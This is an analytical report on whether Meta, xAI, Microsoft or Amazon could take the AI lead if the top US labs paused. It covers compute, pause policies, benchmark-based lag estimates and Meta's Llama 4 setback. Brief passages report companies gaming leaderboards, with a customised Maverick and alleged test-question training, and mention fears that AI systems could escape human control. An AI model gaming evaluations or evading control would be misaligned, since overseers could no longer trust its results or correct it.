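# Whether Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon could take the lead in AI if the top US labs slowed down

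## The question and the companies it concerns

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually set the AI frontier, the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. Four other American companies, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop large models and have very large computing resources. If the three leading labs slowed down, or stopped training more capable models, one of the four might catch up and then push the frontier further. This became a practical concern in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, all voiced support for a slower pace, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, though they did not agree on how to bring it about.

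### What the companies sell

OpenAI sells the chatbot ChatGPT and access to the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, sells the Claude models and applications built on them, such as the programming tool Claude Code. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models, which Google builds into its search engine and rents out through its cloud business. None of the three has stayed ahead for long, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

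Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes most of its money from advertising. Its AI models, formerly the Llama series and now Muse, are used mostly in those apps. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and sells subscriptions to it. It became part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX in early 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. Microsoft sells Windows, office software and the cloud service Azure, and for years it built its Copilot assistants mainly on OpenAI's models. Amazon runs an online shop and Amazon Web Services, a cloud business that rents out computers and AI models, including Amazon's own Nova models and other developers' models such as Claude.

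Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are not equally close to the frontier. In *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (September 2025), Weber and Renbarger counted xAI and Meta as frontier competitors alongside the three leading labs, but cautioned that Meta's expensive new hires might not work well together. They put Microsoft and Amazon among the companies still working out a strategy.

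All four companies do have money from outside AI. "Substantially all" of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI tools, whereas Meta has its advertising and Microsoft its cloud business. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors that it competes for computing capacity with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources than us". A weak model would hurt Meta or Amazon less than it would hurt Anthropic, and either could keep paying for training runs through several failures.

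### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Pre-training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model text from the web, books, computer code and other sources, and the model predicts each successive token, or fragment of a word. Software measures the error in each prediction and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

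Compute, meaning chips and time on them, is the limit here. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a pre-training run as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters used to process each token and D is the number of tokens. A run with one trillion such parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 35 days on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. These round numbers are illustrative, but they fit Anthropic's description of its own runs, which may take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. The company adds that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed."

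Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks on its own. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* explained in 2023, paid workers judge a model's answers, and developers train a second model to imitate the workers' preferences, then use it to train the first. More recently, developers have also used reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that can be scored automatically, such as programming problems with tests that the code passes or fails. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

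Both stages require judgment. Researchers have to choose the mix of data and the design of the network, run small trials, guess which results will hold at a thousand times the size, and work out what went wrong when a large run stalls. Compute, talent and research depth are therefore separate things. A company can buy or rent compute if the chips exist. Talent means people who can design and run this work, and a rich company can hire many of them within months. Research depth is what an organisation has learned and built over time, including recipes tested at scale, internal tools, training environments and knowledge of which experiments failed. New hires bring only some of this with them, so a company can have plenty of chips and famous researchers and still be short of research depth.

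Total compute also overstates what a company can train, because the company uses the same chips to answer customers' requests. Anthropic lists dividing compute between these uses as a business risk, because a bad division may prevent it from training competitive models or serving its customers adequately. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also have to divide their compute between training and serving customers.

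### What taking the lead could mean

"Take the lead" covers at least three outcomes. If the leading labs all stopped on the same day, a follower could match the frontier by later training an equally capable model. It could do this partly by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs. A follower could also move past the frontier by training a model better than any that exists, but it would then have no stronger model to distill. The most demanding outcome is to keep capability rising as fast as it did when three well-equipped labs were racing one another.

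A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Let a pause last T months, and let L be the follower's lag, the time between a leading lab reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Let r be the follower's speed once it is past the frozen frontier, as a fraction of the leading labs' former speed. If the follower needs L months to draw level, then at the end of the pause the frontier stands

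T − r(T − L)

months behind where it would have been without any pause. Take a pause of 24 months and a lag of six. A follower that sustains the old rate (r = 1) cuts the delay to six months, so most of the pause has gone to waste. At half the old rate the delay is 15 months. A follower that draws level and gets stuck there (r = 0) leaves the full 24 months intact, although there is then one more company with a model as capable as the leaders', and the leaders have probably lost customers to it.

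The formula may underestimate how long the follower would take to catch up. It assumes that the last stretch takes no longer than the present lag, but it could take longer if the follower had been moving fast partly by imitating leaders who were still advancing.

So a company can "take the lead" commercially and barely affect the case for a pause. That case depends most on r, and a company's current ranking is only indirect evidence about r.

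### Who would be braking

The answer also depends on how many developers stop. If only one of the three leading labs stops, the other two continue to advance the frontier, and Meta and xAI matter little. If all three stop and nobody else does, the four companies become the best-equipped American developers still free to train, so their abilities matter most in this case. A rule that bound every developer would stop the four as well, and the question would be whether governments could enforce it.

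Enforcing an American slowdown raises the question of what Chinese companies would do. Opponents of a slowdown told NPR that Chinese companies would use it to overtake American ones, and President Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China." Susan Rice, who was national security adviser under President Obama, instead called for a negotiated freeze with China on both training and release until the two governments could make sure that leading AI systems would not escape human control. Nobody has shown how either country would verify such a deal. Chinese developers also complicate the outlook for the four American companies, because both groups could keep training if the three leading labs paused.

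The kind of stop also matters. A pause is a halt to training more capable models, and a slowdown is continued training at a deliberately lower pace. Holding back a finished model differs from both, because the lab still has the model but customers and competitors can't use it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back a finished model in late September 2026 after a poor showing in safety evaluations.

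### The followers as a reason not to pause

Among the leading labs, Anthropic has argued most openly that stopping alone would achieve little because others would carry on. Its commitments have changed along with this argument. In 2023 it already held that leading on safety required building cutting-edge models, and it promised, in its policy on model safeguards, to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate.

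On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, from the newsletter itbb, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a roadmap of safety goals that the company describes as nonbinding, recurring risk reports, and outside expert review in some cases. Anthropic recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that would keep risk low if everyone adopted them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead."

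Kaplan's argument is strongest against one lab stopping alone. If Anthropic paused, the competitors pulling ahead would mainly be OpenAI and Google, so the argument holds however capable Meta or Amazon are. It applies much less to a joint stop by all three labs, because the outcome would then depend on how good the next companies are.

By June, Anthropic had argued in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in R&D World). According to a summary from Fudan University, under this proposal the leading laboratories would coordinate to buy time for safety research and for institutions to adapt, and a single laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* states that Anthropic would pause only if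 competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same.

Much depends on which companies count as being "at the frontier". Weber and Renbarger's 2025 list includes Meta and xAI, so both would have to sign an agreement to stop. If OpenAI and Google are the only others that count, the three top labs could stop together, which would test whether Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon could take the lead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the problem in an essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI listed its three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the labs, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The later steps need other parties' consent, and Amodei is cautious about getting it. He wrote that any agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability"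 or be "limited enough that defection would not be militarily existential."

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, with the American securities regulator on 26 October, followed by *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the October filing closely in his newsletter thezvi, interprets it to mean that Anthropic will accept the embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the other pacing measures only if the whole industry does. He also reports that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better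 ones, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus, as quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. That admission deserves only modest weight, because companies selling shares routinely list even unlikely risks, and listing one is not a forecast that Meta or anyone else would overtake Anthropic. The position on pacing is more informative because it concerns what Anthropic intends to do. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons to take that position, since it has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts to pay for, and it is impossible to tell from the documents which reasons matter more.

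### The worry that a freeze would protect the leaders

Smaller developers fear the opposite, that a slowdown would prevent anyone from overtaking the leading labs. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share." He estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that a freeze would preserve that gap just as both companies were preparing to sell shares. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the lead of the few labs that already have the most compute, capital and distribution.

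Bellamy and Frosst both work for competitors of the leading labs, so they have an interest in the answer. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, has no such obvious stake and made a similar point, that rivals shut out of a market can sell themselves to an incumbent or close. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that paid AI subscriptions will improve more slowly as a result. The claim is unproven, but it suggests that companies face a legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down without government backing.

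The objection that a freeze locks in today's leaders holds only if the freeze also binds the companies behind them. If only the three leading labs stop, everyone else gains time to catch up, which was Anthropic's original worry. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also don't fit well as examples of small firms being shut out, since they already have the compute, capital and distribution on Frosst's list. Under a binding freeze, they would lose the chance to turn those resources into a frontier model.

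## How far the four companies trail the leading labs

How much a trailing company could gain from a pause depends on how far behind it is in time. Analysts can't measure this lag directly, so they estimate it from test scores. They either count the time between a leading lab's model and the company's model reaching the same score, or divide the current gap in scores by the rate at which the leading labs' scores are rising.

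Date matching measures how long after a leading lab a follower reached the same score. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this gap as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, scored 51 on one index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

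Gap division estimates how many years a follower trails the best current model by dividing the gap between them in points by the number of points the frontier rises each year. The points usually come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, a company 6 points behind trails by 6/15 of a year, or about 5 months. At the older rate, it would trail by 9 months.

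The two methods can disagree even on the same data. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months that year, with an average gap of 8 points. Dividing 8 points by the leaders' pace of 15 points a year gives more than six months. The results differ because the frontier moves in jumps, and each jump immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change the date when the leaders reached the follower's current level. For a pause, gap division is probably more relevant because it estimates how long a follower would need to reach a frontier that stopped today, though it assumes the follower can improve as fast as the leaders did.

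### A year at the top, then seven weeks

The list of models that have set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) runs to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and appears to include none from Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. Between then and the summer of 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder.

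That is a poor showing over three and a half years, but it is weak evidence of how far the companies trail the leading labs. When a record lasts seven weeks, a developer that is always two months behind will be missing from the list, just like one that is two years behind.

Meta was much nearer to the first case by the spring of 2026. Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index* reports that Muse Spark, the first Muse model, scored 154 on the ECI in April, the same week the top score rose to 158. That four-point gap is a lag of about three months by gap division. Date matching gives a slightly shorter lag, because the score was close to that of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 generation, which was then about two months old.

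A combined score can hide large weaknesses, though. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, the personal blog llmx-tech lists Muse Spark at 42.5 and the best Gemini model at 76.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Muse Spark scored 59.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1. The gap was under 5 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Meta acknowledged shortfalls in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Those skills are especially important for a company that hopes to use its models to build better ones.

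### The Artificial Analysis index, version by version

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other developers' models, publishes a second combined score, the Intelligence Index. It covers new releases quickly, but the company changes the component tests every few months and rescores older models, so only scores from the same version can be compared. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Muse Spark 52 in April, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By July the same model had a score of 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

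In the July version, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, which was then about four months old. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60. Artificial Analysis said the frontier had grown "from two labs to six in six weeks", but it counted every lab with a model at 51 or above, and 51 was nine points below Fable 5's score.

Meta and xAI then narrowed the gap. In early August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) placed them effectively level in third among US labs. A week later, on a revised scale, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61, against 62 for Claude Fable 5 and 63 for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) called this a return because Grok 4 had briefly led the index in July 2025, until OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month. Claude Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so date matching puts Grok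 4.6 about two months behind. Grok 4.6 also performed about as well as Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark of long office tasks, so the result did not rest only on public tests.

Meta followed on 2 September with Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported an index score of 61 for the generally available version and 62 for a preview limited to Meta's partners. Either score implies a lag of just under three months behind Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out a day later, reportedly scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index, so Meta's preview was nominally ahead of OpenAI's new flagship.

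The models' scores were further apart on the next set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Grok 4.6* gives Meta's model 48 and xAI's 44, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Grok 4.7 reportedly scored 46 on version 4.3.2 of the tests, below Muse Spark 1.3 and 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

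On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger variant, Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gave index scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 56 for Muse Wonder Full, and 53 for both GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, was the first model in that comparison to reach 56, so by release date Meta was three weeks behind.

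That figure was out of date two weeks later, when Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 on 27 October. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new version, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon was next at 50. Muse Wonder Full was among the tested models, so it scored 50 at most, and the gap had grown from 2 points to at least 8. A November copy of Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists that model at 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models. It had gone from one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 20 points behind, though the comparison was still between the same two models.

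Version 5 is probably the better guide. Private test sets or withheld answers now account for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the questions, deliberately or not. The best open-weight model also fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12, which would be expected if public tests had made trailing models in general look closer to the leader than they were. But version 5 also added harder coding and science tasks, and trailing models may be weaker at those. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

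Meta's Muse Wonder Full did lead all models on one part of version 5 of the index, GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents but makes up only 5% of the index. The leading models have kept improving, though. In late November, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reported several leading models tied at 62 on the index, with Claude Fable 5.2 slightly higher at its most expensive setting. Muse Wonder was still Meta's newest release that month, which would leave Meta at least 12 points behind.

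In July, Meta and xAI both had models that scored 51 or above, but Google did not. On version 5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored well below five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta is about as close to Google on these scores as Google is to Anthropic and OpenAI. This section therefore measures how far each company trails the frontier, which in practice means Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Microsoft and Amazon

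Neither Microsoft nor Amazon was among the six labs that Artificial Analysis counted with a score of 51 or above in mid-July. GPT-5.4 had reached that score in early March. If the count covered both companies' best models, each company was then more than four months behind, though the count doesn't show how much more. Microsoft publishes its own comparisons, but they are weak evidence of its rank because Microsoft chooses the tests.

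Amazon introduced Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and business agents, at its cloud conference in December 2026. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI models and chips, said that Ergo beat the open-weight models Amazon had tested but acknowledged that it fell short of the latest closed ones, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Amazon ran those evaluations itself, on private data kept out of training.

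Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026) reports that on one of Amazon's coding tests, Amazon's Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. Opus 5.5 took about 3.5 times as long and cost about ten times as much per task. Ergo shows what Amazon chose to build in late 2026, but it may not show the most that Amazon could build, because Amazon aims it at quick jobs of low or medium difficulty. Amazon had little reason to exaggerate a competitor's lead at its own product launch.

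### Where the measurements go wrong

A model's score depends heavily on its effort setting, which controls how much text it generates while reasoning before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37 at maximum effort, so it would appear to beat Opus 5.5 if compared with the low-effort score. Maximum-effort scores are the right ones to compare when asking who could push the frontier. Muse Spark 1.3 isn't cheaper to make up for its lower score, since it costs $2.39 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at $1.27.

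The software around the model can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into small games without instructions, and a program called a harness passes the game to the model and manages what the model remembers. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to its developer's own tools and 70.3% with the standard harness. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol dropped further, from 98.2% to 54.9%. If one company reports a score from an adapted harness and its competitor reports one from the standard harness, the difference is not a useful measure of lag.

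Companies also choose which tests to publish. Meta's launch material for Muse Wonder Full led with a "Personal Superintelligence Index", on which the model scored 59.1 to Opus 5.5's 55.2, and a legal benchmark, on which it scored 13.1 to the nearest competitor's 8.6. The material also included a health benchmark on which Opus 5.5 scored higher. Griffin (2026) cautioned in Bloomberg's *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* that developers can game benchmarks and that scores don't necessarily reflect real-world performance. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Meta had to deny in 2025 that it trained Llama 4 on test questions.

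Unreleased models make the estimates more likely to understate the four companies' lag than to overstate it. A public score dates from a model's release, but the lab had the model earlier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and let selected partners use it to find software flaws before any public release. If that model was already as capable as Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, then Grok 4.6 was about four months behind Anthropic in August, not two. OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model in September also makes the lag look shorter.

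The trailing companies have unreleased models too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Griffin that Meta had begun work on "larger and more scaled models" by the time Muse Wonder came out. So the true lag exceeds the lag between public releases only by how much longer the leaders hold models back than the followers do. That difference has probably grown, because OpenAI and Anthropic now delay or restrict releases on safety grounds, while a company trying to prove that it has caught up has a strong reason to release its models at once.

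### Open-weight models as a comparison

Any company can download an open-weight model and continue training it, if the licence allows. A well-funded developer therefore need not trail the leading labs by much more than the best open-weight model does. If Microsoft's own models were a year behind, it could still start from an open-weight model about four months behind on the ECI.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months and about 7 points, but more specialised tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model in cybersecurity matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index also suggests a longer lag, since the best models whose weights were actually available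 in October scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

The strongest open-weight developers are much smaller than Meta and xAI, yet in July the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 57, above both Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1. On version 5 of the benchmark, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, scored 46, within a few points of Muse Wonder Full. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Meta's far larger resources had therefore given it a modest lead over companies whose models anyone can copy. However, a developer that starts from a downloaded model doesn't gain the experience of building it, and still has to learn how to make the next one.

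### Estimates for each company

The ranges below are judgments based on these scores. They measure the lag between public releases, so counting the leaders' unreleased models could add a month or two.

The low end of Meta's range reflects its strong October result, and the high end reflects its four-month lag in July and its fall on version 5. For xAI, Grok 4.6's two-month lag is too low an estimate now that Grok 4.7 has disappointed. The top score on the index rose 9 points between early March and early June, so a 12-point deficit would be about four months at that pace, although the conversion is rough and the scores come from different versions. Amazon's range starts from the lag of open-weight models because the company's own tests put Ergo slightly ahead of those it tried. The range extends well beyond that lag because no independent result supports Amazon's tests. Microsoft's range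 has a lower bound, but there is hardly any evidence for an upper one.

| Company | Model behind the estimate | Lag behind the frontier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full, October 2026 | 1 to 5 months | Moderate: many independent scores, but index versions disagree |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 | 3 to 6 months | Fairly low: good data for Grok 4.6, one score for Grok 4.7 |
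| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | 4 to 12 months | Low: Amazon's own tests only |
| Microsoft | None at 51 or above in July 2026 | More than 4 months, possibly over a year | Very low: an absence from one list |

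## Meta's research laboratory and the failure of Llama 4

Meta was much further behind the frontier in April 2025 than it is now. That month it released Llama 4, the last generation of its Llama language models, and the best publicly downloadable version trailed the frontier by roughly seven months to a year. Yet by then Meta had run one of the world's most respected AI laboratories for more than eleven years. The laboratory's history is a good test of whether a strong research tradition is enough to produce frontier language models.

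### A laboratory built for open research

Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook AI Research, or FAIR, in late 2013 with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research, recalled that competition for researchers was already fierce when FAIR began and that Zuckerberg went to the AI conference NeurIPS himself to recruit them. LeCun wanted ambitious long-term goals, freedom for researchers and open publication. Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* put the early team at about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers. By 2018 FAIR had labs in eight cities.

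FAIR published early and gave away much of its code. A few of its researchers started PyTorch, software for building and training neural networks, which Facebook announced in 2017. PyTorch is now one of the most widely used tools of its kind, according to *Meta's AI struggles* from Capacity Media.

Another priority was self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting a hidden or future part of it. Pre-training a language model is self-supervised learning on text, so FAIR was working on the principle behind ChatGPT years before its release. But when Facebook described the laboratory's first five years, its main example was a machine that learns how the physical world behaves by predicting the next frames of a video.

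FAIR's work did improve Facebook's existing services. Its translation research made Facebook's translations about 11% more accurate, and Facebook used the lab's text-classification software in 19 languages. Meta had more trouble with new AI products. It shelved M, an assistant in its Messenger app, in 2018 because M relied too heavily on human trainers, and it withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after a few days because of its errors.

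### From LLaMA to Llama 3

FAIR built the first LLaMA, released in February 2023. Later versions came from a separate Generative AI group, which also had to supply Meta's apps. LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first one. Most of the first LLaMA's fourteen authors had left Meta by the time Llama 4 came out, including Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-founded the French developer Mistral AI in 2023.

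The models nevertheless got much closer to the frontier for a while. The ECI scores in the table come from Epoch AI's pages on *Llama 2-70B*, *Llama 3-70B*, *Llama 3.1-405B*, *Llama 3.3 70B* and *Llama 4 Maverick*. The last two scores for the leaders come from Epoch AI's frontier trend data.

| Meta's model | Release | ECI | Rank at release | Best competitor by then | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
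| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 106 | 4th of 19 | GPT-4, 122 | 16 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 121 | 5th of 50 | GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, 126 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 128 | 2nd of 67 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 126 | 12th of 83 | o1-mini, 137 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 132 | 15th of 101 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 145 | 13 |

Llama 3.1-405B, named for its 405 billion parameters, was Meta's high point. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) judged it competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet based on its benchmark results. The December gap slightly exaggerates how suddenly Meta fell behind afterward, because Llama 3.3 was a much smaller model. But OpenAI had also introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and Meta had no comparable model. Developers train reasoning models, mainly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem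 at length before answering.

### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Meta announced three models in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). All use a mixture of experts, a design that splits parts of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The whole model has to be held in memory, but each token takes much less computation. Two of the models, Scout and Maverick, have 109 billion and 400 billion parameters, and both use only 17 billion for any one token. Meta advertised a context window of 10 million tokens for Scout, which is the amount of text it could supposedly take in at once.

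Behemoth was the largest, with nearly two trillion parameters, of which it used 288 billion per token. It was still in training, but Meta was already using it to train Maverick through distillation. Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. However, Meta called it state of the art only among "non-reasoning models", and compared it with Gemini 2.0 Pro although Google had released the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro days earlier.

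Meta published enough figures to estimate the size of the Behemoth run. With about 30 trillion training tokens, the 6ND rule gives

6 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta reported using 32,000 chips, each sustaining 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would have taken about 48 days. The run would have used only about 1.4 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B, if the latter trained on 15 trillion tokens, as the research firm SemiAnalysis states.

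Meta never released Behemoth. The engineer Glenn Lockwood, in notes that cite press reporting, writes that the company abandoned it because it performed poorly. He also calls the whole Llama 4 family a failure, "as far as I can tell".

### The version on the leaderboard

The dispute over Llama 4's scores began with LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Maverick, a Llama 4 model, entered in second place with a score of 1417. Meta said in its announcement that the score came from an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

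LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers, which were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena corrected for style, and that the released version of Maverick ranked 32nd. LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and the label included the word "Experimental". The ranking of 32nd probably also understates Maverick's quality, because the scores were close together and some older models ranked above widely used newer ones.

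Meta had also tested many versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found as many as 27 private Meta models on the site in one month before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will tend to overstate its model's quality. For example, if 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random errors, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. The paper reported that Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also benefited from private testing. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard.

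Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports a more serious accusation. An anonymous poster who claimed to have resigned from Meta alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test questions into post-training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied this, and nobody has produced evidence for it.

### What independent tests found

Maverick did reasonably well on standard tests. Artificial Analysis first gave it 49 on its index at the time, just below GPT-4o at 50 and DeepSeek's latest V3 model at 53. Maverick also beat Meta's older Llama 3.1-405B, scoring 67% to 51% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 73% to 50% on hard mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI. It did so with about one twenty-fourth as many parameters per token, a real gain in efficiency.

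Llama 4 did much worse on long texts. In a test by the fiction site Fiction.live, models had to follow a complicated story and work out what its characters knew. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. That length is little more than 1% of Scout's advertised window. Al-Dahle blamed the mixed early reports on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly. That might explain some of the complaints, but when Artificial Analysis later corrected how it read the models' answers, Maverick gained only one point.

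Meta was now far behind by either method from the previous section. Epoch AI measured a rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models, and at that rate Maverick's 13-point gap amounts to about 11 months. Date matching gives a lag of at least six and a half months, because o1-mini had passed Maverick's score the previous September.

### What went wrong with Behemoth

*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), which SemiAnalysis published three months after Llama 4's release, gives the most detailed technical account of the failure. It introduces its list of causes with "we believe", and Meta has not confirmed them, so the list should count as informed conjecture.

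Patel and colleagues first blame the way Behemoth handled long texts. In a standard language model, attention lets each token draw on all earlier ones, but the computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length. Meta cut the text into fixed chunks to save memory, so in most layers the first token of a chunk could not draw on any earlier text. A model that reasons at length will write past the end of a chunk and lose track of its earlier steps. They add that Meta lacked the internal tests that would have exposed the problem.

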